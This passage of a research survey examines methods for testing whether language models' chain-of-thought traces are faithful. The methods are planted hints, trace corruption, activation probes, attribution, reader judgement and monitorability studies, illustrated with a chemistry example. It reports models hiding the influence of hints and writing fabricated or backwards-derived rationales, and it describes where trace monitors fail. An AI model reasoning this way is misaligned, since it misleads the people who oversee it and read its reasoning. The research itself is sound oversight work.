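Turpin and colleagues introduced the first test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which Barez and colleagues summarise. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

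For the paracetamol reaction, the test has three steps:

1. Ask for the product 20 times without a hint. Suppose the model answers paracetamol 19 times and the ester once.
2. Add the sentence "A colleague who has run this reaction thinks the product is `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(N)cc1`" and ask 20 more times. Suppose the model now gives the ester 13 times.
3. Read those 13 traces and count how many cite the colleague's suggestion as a reason. Suppose four do.

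Only the prompt changed, so the hint probably caused about 12 of the 13 ester answers. In nine cases, a chemist reading the trace would not have learned this. The trace might instead contain a confident claim that the oxygen is the more reactive site.

A positive result is therefore good causal evidence that something influenced the answer without appearing in the trace, but it reveals little about what the model does without a planted hint. For example, a model may have memorised the product and still write a consistent derivation. Barez and colleagues note that only access to the model's internals can expose such a shortcut. If the hint doesn't change the answer, the test gives no information about the trace.

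The count in step 3 also depends on the scoring method. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) cites an experiment by Young in which a keyword search and a language-model judge scored the same data at 74.4% and 69.7%, respectively. The choice of method was enough to reverse rankings.

Researchers can look for the causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary prompts instead of planting hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the program's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A good explanation of the mistake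 should let a reader predict that result. This is a practical test of an explanation, but it covers only the model's behaviour, not the computation behind it.

### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues think a trace is unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Their definition requires a faithful trace to include every causally important factor, though not every computation, and such a hint is one of those factors. They also describe a case in which a model omitted the hint and invented reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended at 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

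But Zaman and Srivastava caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether an omission shows that a trace is unfaithful.

The paracetamol example suggests why the inference can go too far. The colleague's suggestion might lead the model to begin its trace by claiming that oxygen is the more reactive site, and the rest might follow from that claim. Correcting the claim would then change the answer back to paracetamol. The trace would contain the false premise that produced the ester, but not the suggestion that led the model to adopt it. This omission matters little to a chemist checking the product, but someone checking whether the model defers to colleagues needs to see the suggestion.

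So it matters whether the hint affects the answer through the trace or independently of it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They cut each trace after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from each cut, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it changed that share by more than 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B answered 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step without a hint, compared with 15% when a hint suggested an answer.

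In most of the hinted cases, then, the answer was nearly settled before the model wrote anything, and even sentences that mentioned the hint made no difference. This favours the view of Barez and colleagues, at least for one small model and one type of question. It isn't conclusive, because a step can be necessary without changing the expected outcome, as when the model needs a calculation and would write it every time.

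Mentioning a hint doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied Chem-R) gave a model questions with a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In a selected set of cases, 73% of traces mentioned the expert, but the researchers point out that this doesn't show how the claim affected the answer. Omitting a hint does show that a trace is incomplete. To test whether the trace is also a rationalisation, researchers have to change the trace itself.

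### Edits to the trace

Lanham and colleagues introduced this second test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Sun, Wang and colleagues describe the test's four standard edits in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). Suppose the model's trace for the paracetamol reaction has three steps: the nitrogen is more reactive than the oxygen; the nitrogen attacks a carbon of the anhydride; acetate leaves and an amide remains.

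| Edit | In the example | Result if the answer depends on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Keep only the first step and ask for the product | a less certain or different answer |
| Corrupt | Write that the oxygen is more reactive, then let the model continue | the ester |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first step and let the model continue | still paracetamol |
| Replace | Put a row of dots in place of the whole trace | a less certain or different answer |

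Paraphrasing the trace is a check on the other three tests. If rewording it without changing its meaning switches the model's answer from paracetamol to the ester, something other than the meaning is affecting the answer.

If the corrupted trace leads the model to answer with the ester, the altered sentence affected the answer. But this doesn't prove that the model relied on the original sentence, because it may follow whatever text is already in the trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that models can follow a misleading trace even when they hardly need their own reasoning. When the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about historical events, replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers, but a misleading trace changed more than half of them in all five models tested.

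If the model still answers paracetamol after the corruption, it may have ignored the false sentence, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it in writing. The second outcome is much more reassuring because a reader can see the correction. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call these outcomes silent bypass and self-correction, and they used a language model to tell them apart. The share counted as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the model's instructions. The number of answers that became wrong is a much more reliable result.

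A finer version of the test measures the model's confidence as well as its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, and divide it by the typical spread of that model's scores. If this margin is $m$ with the clean trace and $m'$ with the corrupted one, the loss of confidence in percent is

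$$100 \times \frac{m - m'}{|m|}$$

A fall from 4 to 1 gives 75. On a set of logic puzzles, the average was 84.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, so corrupting Gemma's traces made it more confident in the right answer on average, although it solved 99% of the puzzles. Across models and tasks, corrupting a step had the greatest effect about 70–85% of the way through the trace and little effect after that. One weakness is that Ye and colleagues also delete everything after the corrupted step, so the loss of confidence reflects the missing steps as well as the error.

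### Reading the answer before the trace

A third test looks for the answer inside the model before the trace begins. Cox and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the activations, the numbers that a layer of the network passes on, at the last piece of text before the trace. From 500 training questions they computed the average activation for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", $\mu_{\text{yes}}$, and the same average for "no", $\mu_{\text{no}}$. The difference is a direction in the space of activations:

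$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activation points along $w$. Its quality is the AUC, the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC of the probe |
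|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe performed worst on logical deduction, where the trace helped most. One would expect this if the model works out those answers while writing the trace.

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the direction has a causal role by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model wrote its trace and answer. This changed answers more often than equally large changes in random perpendicular directions. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi instead wrote that he is a basketball player and reached the opposite answer. In other cases, the stated facts stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

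This is good evidence that information about the final answer exists before the trace and can influence the answer. But the team also steered the model while it wrote the final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the trace. On one model trained to reason with RL, the probes had some success but steering had little.

A trace can still affect the answer even when a probe can predict that answer before the model writes the trace. On the sports task, the probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.956, but replacing the trace with dots changed 52% of the answers in a sample that the model had originally answered correctly. The model seems to have strongly favored one answer before it started to write, but still needed the trace, or something in its place, to reach a final answer.

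Reaction prediction would also need a different probe, because the answer could be any of a vast number of molecules. One could train a probe on a narrower choice, such as whether nitrogen or oxygen attacks, using many reactions in which either could.

More general tools for reading activations have not yet solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested three, including one that describes activations in ordinary language. They gave the tools' output to an AI agent that had to predict whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent was no more accurate with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The output usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never contained a statement that one caused the other.

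### Attribution and information flow

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the text contributed to the answer. The gradient method asks how strongly the model's error on the answer would respond to a tiny change in the internal representation of each token. If $g_t$ is the size of that response for token $t$, the share that falls on the trace is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{trace}} g_t}{\sum_{t \in \text{all text}} g_t}$$

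Another method, CC-SHAP, estimates which words in the prompt matter for the trace and which matter for the answer, then compares the two patterns. If the model's answer depends mainly on the colleague's suggestion but its trace depends on the two molecules, the patterns will differ.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put such measurements into a common framework. Information from the prompt $P$ can reach the answer $A$ through the trace $C$, or it can take a direct route that skips the trace. They require three properties of a faithful trace:

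| Property | Definition | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low | Show the trace to another model and see how sure it is of the answer |
| Completeness | $I(P; A \mid C)$, what the prompt adds once the trace is known, is near zero | Stop the answer from drawing on the prompt and see how much the prediction changes |
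| Necessity | The answer depends causally on the trace | Stop the answer from drawing on the trace and see how much the prediction changes |

The last two measurements work by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text. The size of the change is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for completeness is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives paracetamol a probability of 0.9 and the ester 0.1, and blocking the prompt makes both 0.5. The divergence is then $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. It would be zero if the prediction had not changed.

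A trace can have any of these properties without the others. If a model recalls paracetamol from memory and then writes a textbook derivation, the derivation is sufficient but not necessary. If the colleague's hint determines the answer but never appears in the trace, the trace is incomplete.

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did so in 54.3%. The gradient measures and the sufficiency measure also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the blocking measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful, so the team relies mainly on gradients.

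This validation is weak because it compares only two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would put two models in the right order half the time. The standard of comparison was whether the trace acknowledged the hint, and that standard is itself disputed. Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes, while replacing "nitrogen" with "oxygen" is a large change.

Testing for completeness raises a further problem in chemistry. To write the product of a reaction, a model usually has to copy most of the starting molecules from the prompt. If the trace correctly explains which nitrogen reacts but doesn't repeat the full SMILES strings, blocking the prompt will ruin the answer. The trace would then score as incomplete even if it were a faithful account of the chemistry.

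### Judgement by readers

The simplest test is to ask experts. Narayanan and colleagues had five chemists, four with doctorates and one doctoral candidate, each rate 15 of ether0's traces. The chemists used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the trace contained no "contrived or performative reasoning", that the model had reached its answer from the trace alone without sudden leaps, and that the trace showed exploration, such as backtracking. Narayanan and colleagues describe the reasoning as generally coherent and proceeding logically from question to answer.

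The second statement was labeled "Faithful", but a reader can't observe whether a model used only its trace. A chemist can see whether the answer follows from the text, which is closer to plausibility. If a model produced paracetamol by swapping one piece of a SMILES string for another, then wrote a good textbook explanation around the answer, it would deserve the highest rating on this scale. The ratings are still useful for finding gaps in an argument. The exploration rating needs particular care because ether0's developers had deliberately kept phrases like "Let me check" in its training data.

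Du and colleagues tested whether the text of a trace reveals which steps matter. They measured the importance of each step in mathematics traces with the cut-and-continue method described earlier, then asked language models to identify the important steps by reading. Important steps can be hard to recognize this way. In their example, a geometry solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer, but the second, about the position of one point, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

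Even the best untrained judge scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Training helped, but mainly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked as most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with only 8–16% in correct solutions, where repeating the measurement itself would have achieved 72%.

No human readers took part, so chemists might do better on chemistry traces. But the judges had thousands of measured examples to learn from, and a chemist reading a trace doesn't. The result also matters for process rewards, because many depend on a model's judgement of individual steps.

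### Do the measures agree?

If all these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one test should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three models on science and logic questions. For each question, they sampled several traces, scored them with one test, and used either SFT or DPO to train the model to prefer the trace rated most faithful. They then ran the other tests on the trained model.

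Four of the measures were the edits described above, and a fifth, which served only to score the trained models, was CC-SHAP. The sixth used unlearning: it alters the model's weights to remove the knowledge expressed in one step of the trace, and counts the trace as faithful if the answer then changes. (They left out planted hints because the results depend so much on how one detects an acknowledgement.)

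Training on one edit improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the edits were interchangeable, nearly all 72 should have improved, while random changes would improve about 36. For example, gains did not transfer reliably between corruption and paraphrasing, perhaps because corruption rewards a model whose answer changes easily and paraphrasing rewards one whose answer stays the same.

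The unlearning measure agreed better with the other measures. Training on it improved the other five (the four edits and CC-SHAP) in 47 of 55 cases, and training on an edit improved the unlearning measure in 40 of 48. The size of the gain varied a lot. On the science questions, training on the replacement test achieved about 83% of the gain from training directly on unlearning, while training on corruption achieved about a fifth.

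So the tests overlap, but no single score measures faithfulness in general. A study that reports only one edit should name it and limit its claim to that edit. The counts above also don't reflect how large each change was, and some of the smallest changes could be noise.

### Easy and hard questions

The same test can give very different results on different questions. Jia and Mu corrupted one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer, deleted the rest, and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer much more often on benchmarks that the model found hard:

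| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These rows aren't directly comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics traces and inserted false statements in the others, so they also tried each kind of corruption on the other kind of task. The difficulty of the task mattered more than the type of corruption. False statements on GSM8K led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in the harder arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format is the same throughout, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for obscure facts about the world.

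Du and colleagues found a similar pattern without corrupting anything. Traces for hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, and traces for easier problems did so less often.

Corruption does more damage on hard questions, perhaps because the model depends more on its reasoning there, as Jia and Mu suggest, and perhaps also because it is worse at recognising a false statement in a subject it knows poorly. Human annotators also disagreed with some of the labels on BIG-Bench Hard. They judged that the model had ignored the corrupted step in 40% of one group of apparent errors, so the true figure for the hardest benchmark may be somewhat lower.

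A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was less affected by corrupted steps, and the effect depended less on difficulty. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-AI trained that model by imitation alone, so any habit of checking steps must have come from R1's traces.

For chemistry, an average over all reactions could therefore be misleading. The synthesis of paracetamol is so well known that a model may give the right product whatever its trace contains. With an unfamiliar ring-forming reaction, the answer is more likely to depend on the trace. A fair test would group reactions by how often the model solves them and report the results for each group separately.

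### Keeping only correct answers

Many studies, including those by Jia and Mu and by Ye and colleagues, test only traces that ended in a correct answer. Cox and colleagues do the same when they edit the trace. The restriction is understandable, since it is hard to say what a corrupted step should do to an answer that was already wrong, but it means the results describe only traces that led to correct answers.

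Pan and Pan worked out the size of the effect. Let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an intervention. Among correct answers, the success rate is $\mathbb{E}[AC]/\mathbb{E}[C]$, and over all answers it is $\mathbb{E}[A]$. The difference between the two is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[AC] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[C]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

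Keeping only correct answers is harmless if $A$ and $C$ are unrelated, or if the model is always right. Otherwise it shifts the result.

They measured the shift on arithmetic problems in which each value depends on earlier ones. The intervention changed one intermediate value, and a program computed the correct new answer. GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of 1,000 problems. Among the 515 problems it had originally solved, the rate was 58.1%, so leaving out the others raised the estimate by 7.4 percentage points. The estimate also rose for three other models, by 1.6 to 6.0 points, but the increase was statistically significant for only one.

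The size of this gap may differ on other tests. Pan and Pan presented the changed problem as a separate task, so their measure is close to accuracy on a second, similar problem, which a model is more likely to solve if it solves the first. They also counted missing answers as failures, which made the gap larger.

In other tests, the bias could go the other way. Jia and Mu found that traces matter more on hard questions. If that also holds for individual questions, a study that keeps only correct answers will include too many easy questions and make answers look less dependent on traces than they are. This is a concern for a model such as the smaller reaction predictor built by Aneesh and colleagues, which was wrong on more than half of the test reactions even after all its training.

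### Why monitoring needs separate evidence

A trace can be useful to an observer without being faithful. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its trace. According to Li, Ma and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argue that this is the property that matters when monitoring a model in use. Suppose that whenever the model adopts a colleague's suggested product for the paracetamol reaction, it writes "my own analysis agrees with the suggestion" without having done any analysis. The sentence misdescribes the process, but a simple search for it would find every affected answer.

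Conversely, a trace may reflect the computation accurately but be too technical or compressed for a monitor to judge. Evidence that a trace is faithful therefore doesn't show that a monitor will succeed, or vice versa.

Li, Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two case studies. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 analysed computer code for security flaws. The team found a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning had a counterpart inside the model. The team then used a jury of three language models to grade the analyses. The jury was given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference solution, but its grades were exactly right in only 42% of cases. Giving every analysis the most common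 grade would have been right in 53%.

In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three jurors accepted this, but the overflow could not occur because the functions the program uses all stop at the first null character. Two human experts who graded the analyses agreed moderately well, which suggests that the problem was the jury rather than a lack of information.

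The second study used the questions with a false expert endorsement. A monitor correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer in all 22 selected cases. Seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed. But in these cases the changed answers always matched the expert's wrong option and the unchanged ones were always correct, so a monitor could have done equally well without reading the trace.

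Both studies are small, and neither is a clean example of one property without the other, because the first did not establish that the traces were faithful and the second did not establish that they were unfaithful. They do show that a claim about monitoring needs a test on new cases and a comparison with a monitor that sees only the answer. This comparison is easy to overlook in reaction prediction, where a program that looks only at the final SMILES string can already detect an invalid molecule or a wrong count of atoms. A monitor that reads traces is therefore useful only if it catches errors that such a program would miss.

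## Are the chemical claims in a trace true, and does the answer depend on them?

A program can check some of a trace's chemical claims against the molecule, and editing the trace can show whether the answer depends on those claims. Li and colleagues did both with four released models: Chem-R, ChemDFM-R, ether0, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Each model answered 16,107 questions in twelve task variants. Nine come from S²-Bench, in which the model follows an instruction to generate, edit or optimise a molecule.

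### How the checker works

The checker looks for functional groups that a trace mentions but that none of the relevant structures contains. It works in five steps:

1. Split the response into the trace and the final answer.
2. Search the trace for names of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule, using a curated list of names and synonyms.
3. On description-to-molecule questions, discard groups that the trace mentions only as the source of a transformation. A trace may say that an ester comes from a carboxylic acid without claiming that the ester still contains the acid.
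4. Turn each remaining claim into a structural query, usually in SMARTS, a pattern language related to SMILES.
5. Have RDKit search for the pattern in every structure that could support the claim.

The evidence that can support a claim depends on the task:

| Task | Questions | Evidence that can support a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule from a description | 3,300 | groups named in the description, predicted molecule, recorded molecule |
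| Description of a molecule | 3,300 | input molecule |
| Retrosynthesis | 5,007 | target molecule, predicted starting materials |
| S²-Bench | 4,500 | source molecule, groups named in the instruction, predicted molecule |

If nothing on the list supports a claim, Li and colleagues call it an extrinsic reasoning fabrication. (They use "intrinsic" for traces that contradict themselves.)

Suppose a model reads a description of paracetamol and writes the correct SMILES string, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, after a trace that claims four groups. With simplified queries, the check looks like this:

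| Claimed group | Query | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Amide | `C(=O)N` | yes |
| Benzene ring | `c1ccccc1` | yes |
| Hydroxyl | `[OH]` | yes |
| Carboxylic acid | `C(=O)[OH]` | no |

In a carboxylic acid, the hydroxyl is on the same carbon as a double-bonded oxygen, but paracetamol's hydroxyl is on the ring. Unless the description mentioned an acid, the fourth claim is a fabrication.

For a trace with $m$ claims, let $g_i$ be 1 if something supports claim $i$ and 0 otherwise. The unsupported rate $u$ and the fabrication score ER are

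$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i, \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \min(100, \kappa u)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is 75 for writing a molecule from a description and 60 for the other tasks. Here $u = 1 - 3/4 = 0.25$, so the score is 18.75. The same trace would score 15 on another task, so the score is not a percentage and can't be compared directly across tasks. If all four claims were false, the score would be 75, plus an extra penalty for any invented classes of molecule.

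### What the checker can miss

One author with chemistry expertise reviewed 257 extracted claims without knowing which model had written them or what the checker had decided, and confirmed 249 (96.9%). If the checker counted every misread claim as a fabrication, those errors alone would add about three percentage points to the fabrication rate.

The checker's recall, the share of all relevant claims that it finds, is unknown. The checker misses false claims whose wording is not on its list, so a "clean" trace is one in which it detected no fabrication, though some may be present. Recall may also vary by model. A model that describes chemistry in unusual phrases would look more truthful than it is, so small differences between models are hard to trust.

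The checker also tests little beyond whether a group is present, so it would probably miss an error like the wrong nitrogen in Kimi K3's amide-coupling trace. It can't check claims about why one site reacts faster than another either, and those may matter more to a chemist than a list of groups.

### How often models invent groups

All four models regularly fabricated claims, and even the most reliable one fabricated about one claim in seven. Their average fabrication scores across the twelve variants ranged from 7.6 to 26.4. On description-to-molecule questions, 35% of Chem-R's traces contained at least one fabrication.

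Correct answers gave little protection. Chem-R's responses on this task divide as follows (the second row comes from subtracting the first from the reported totals):

| Answer | No fabrication detected | At least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |

About 31% of the right answers followed a trace with a fabrication, compared with roughly 37% of the wrong ones. The average fabrication score was 6.4 for right answers and 6.8 for wrong ones, and its correlation with correctness was below 0.02 in absolute value. The correlation was also tiny for describing molecules (−0.04) and for retrosynthesis (−0.05). On S²-Bench, Chem-R was slightly more accurate when its trace contained a fabrication.

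Part of this weak relationship may come from the definition. Suppose the model in the paracetamol example had acted on its false claim and answered with `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(C(=O)O)cc1`, which has a carboxylic acid in place of the hydroxyl. The checker would find the acid in the predicted molecule, count the claim as grounded and give the trace a score of zero, even though it counts the same claim as a fabrication when the answer is correct.

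This makes sense for testing whether a claim has any support, but it could hide a link between false claims and wrong answers. Rescoring the traces against the recorded molecule alone would show how much this matters. The finding about right answers isn't affected, because the predicted and recorded molecules are the same in those cases.

Uncertainty didn't explain the differences in error scores between models either. Li and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation was similar across models, but their overall error scores differed several-fold. The model with the longest traces had the highest fabrication score, though with so few models, this may be only weak evidence that length matters.

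### Changing a claim in the trace or in the question

To find out whether the answers depend on these claims, Li and colleagues replaced group names in the trace with wrong ones and had the model write its answer again. As a control, they replaced the names with synonyms. They also put a wrong group into the question itself. These are Chem-R's results, counting only answers that were originally correct:

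| Change | Answers that became wrong | Responses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the trace | 2.3% | 4,936 |
| Wrong groups in the trace | 7% | 4,950 |
| Wrong groups in the trace, matched set | 5.1% (34) | 669 |
| Wrong group in the question, matched set | 41.3% (276) | 669 |
| Another molecule's whole trace | about 30% | 4,950 |

The matched set contains only the responses for which both tests gave a result, so the gap between 5.1% and 41.3% does not come from comparing different questions. Across the models and types of task compared, wrong groups in the trace turned 1–11% of correct answers incorrect, and wrong groups in the question turned 16–78% incorrect.

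A separate test measured the probability of the original answer without generating a new one. Changing one group name in Chem-R's trace lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.0007, while changing the group in the question lowered it by 0.20. For a 30-token answer, the first change reduces the answer's probability by about 2%, and the second reduces it by a factor of about 400. The trace stayed the same when the question changed, so a correct statement in the trace did not make up for a false one in the question.

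Changing claims in Chem-R's trace had almost no effect on the answer's probability, whether the claims were repeated from the question or derived by the model. Li and colleagues tested the two kinds separately because the model might have been ignoring only the names repeated from the question.

The tested functional-group claims thus had little influence on the answer, though the wrong name seems to have changed it in a few percent of cases. Li and colleagues describe the 7% as close to the synonym control, but it is three times as high, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference across nearly 5,000 responses.

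The large effect of editing the question mainly confirms that the group matters to the problem. A description that names a different group describes a different molecule, so a competent model ought to change its answer. This is clearest on S²-Bench, where the instruction may name the group to add, and where ChemDFM-R's answers produced the highest figure, 78%. A model can also reasonably follow the question when its own notes contradict it, although a reader would want the trace to mention the conflict.

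These edits were all made to traces with correct answers, and Chem-R answered only 41% of the description-to-molecule questions correctly. Answers to harder questions might depend more on the trace, as Jia and Mu found outside chemistry. The edits also don't show whether invented groups cause wrong answers. To test that, one could take a trace that ended in a wrong answer, replace the invented group with a real one, and see whether the answer improves.

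### Replacing the whole trace

When Li and colleagues gave the model another molecule's trace, about 30% of correct answers became wrong. Something in the trace besides the group names must therefore affect the answer.

They also sampled eight answers per question and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread over more molecules. Replacing the trace with another molecule's raised the entropy by 0.05 to 0.32, depending on the model. Changing the group names to wrong ones raised it by 0.03 to 0.04 in the three models built on Llama. The smallest increase from replacing the whole trace was therefore only slightly larger than the increases from changing the names.

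The 30% figure may have arisen because the model lost information it needed, or because the other trace misled it with details of the wrong molecule. Removing the trace avoids the misleading details, but a model trained to write a trace may answer in an unusual way without one.

Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, show how large that problem can be. Two of them also worked on the Chem-R study. They examined the model from *LatentChem*, which replaces the written trace with a short series of internal vectors, called latent steps. The table shows its scores for describing 200 molecules on METEOR, which measures word overlap with a reference description:

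| Latent steps | METEOR |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.156 |
| Another molecule's | 0.153 |
| None | 0.061 |

Removing the latent steps sharply lowered the METEOR score, which covers only the final answer, but most of the text missing from that answer had moved into the reasoning before it. Without latent steps, the model wrote numbered reasoning and then a final answer of about 17 words instead of 123, so the full response was almost as long as before. When Lu and colleagues asked for a descriptive paragraph in the answer, the score recovered 57% of the loss. When a language model graded the chemistry of the full responses, those written with latent steps had no clear advantage.

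A single set of steps, averaged over 40 other molecules, worked about as well as steps made for each molecule. Lu and colleagues conclude that the steps act mostly like a prompt that sets the form of the answer. *LatentChem* had reported that performance tended to fall when random noise replaced the early steps, and interpreted this as evidence that those steps hold information about the solution. But when Lu and colleagues used random values with the same average and spread as real steps, the score stayed at or above 97.5% of the original. The drop in *LatentChem* may have occurred because the noise was unlike the values the model normally processes.

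Giving Chem-R another molecule's trace makes many of its answers wrong, whereas giving LatentChem another molecule's latent steps hardly changes its scores. The content of Chem-R's written traces therefore seems to affect its answers, but it isn't yet clear which part of the content does.

### Corrupted SMILES drafts

Chem-R often drafts pieces of SMILES in its trace before it gives the final string. Li and colleagues took correct responses that contained such a draft and replaced the draft with a valid string for a wrong structure, leaving the surrounding prose unchanged. This made 11.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.7% when they changed the group names in the same set of responses.

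If the "draft" is just the final answer written early, the model may only be copying it. The complete answer appears in about 14% of Chem-R's traces. But 77% of the traces with drafts contained only part of the structure, and corrupting those partial drafts spoiled 11.5% of answers, almost the same share.

Li and colleagues also replaced the draft with a placeholder, which spoiled fewer answers than replacing it with a wrong structure. They infer that a wrong draft redirects the answer, in addition to any harm from losing the original draft. This is good evidence that Chem-R can follow its drafts, but weaker evidence that it needs them. Outside chemistry, Cox and colleagues similarly found that models followed misleading traces on questions they could answer almost as well without a trace.

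The effect is also modest. A wrong draft spoiled 11.4% of answers, well below the 30% for replacing the whole trace. The two figures cover different sets of responses, so the difference between them is not the share due to other text. Still, drafts probably account for only part of what the trace contributes. A version of Chem-R that the team trained further to avoid fabrications depended on its drafts more, with 31.9% of answers spoiled.

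ChemDFM-R serves as the negative control because it writes a SMILES draft in only 8% of its correct traces. Corrupting those drafts made 7.3% of the answers wrong, about two-thirds of Chem-R's rate, so ChemDFM-R is an imperfect control. The rarity of the drafts is stronger evidence that the model doesn't usually need them, because it gave 92% of its correct answers without writing one.

### Which words the answer is sensitive to

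For a broader comparison, Li and colleagues used a gradient measure called saliency to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token of the trace. If $e_j$ is the vector that represents token $j$, $x$ the question, $T$ the trace and $A$ the answer, the saliency is

$$s_j = \left| e_j \cdot \nabla_{e_j} \log P(A \mid x, T) \right|$$

They then calculated the enrichment of each token type by dividing its share of the total saliency by its share of the trace. If SMILES fragments make up 10% of a trace and receive 25% of the saliency, their enrichment is 2.5, where 1 is average.

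| Model | Enrichment of SMILES fragments | Words for functional groups | Attention within the trace favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 2.5 | below average | SMILES fragments |
| ether0 | 1.6 | below average (0.6) | SMILES fragments, about two to one |
| ChemDFM-R | 1.2 | below average | words for functional groups |

For Chem-R, the saliency results agree with those from the edits, with SMILES fragments mattering more than group names. In ChemDFM-R, SMILES fragments receive only 1% of total saliency. Its answers seem more sensitive to words about the molecular framework, numbered positions and chemical names. Li and colleagues are cautious about this because their token categories don't separate these cues well.

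For ether0, the evidence that the answer depends on the draft comes only from saliency and attention, without a test that corrupts the draft. Saliency measures the effect of tiny changes, so high saliency doesn't show that a larger change to the draft would alter the answer. SMILES fragments in a trace also often resemble the answer, so copying a few characters could raise their saliency even if the model had already determined the structure. Across the two Chem-R versions and ChemDFM-R, corrupting the draft did spoil more answers when saliency was higher, but three data points, two from the same model family, are too few to predict the result for ether0.

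### Does the scratchpad help?

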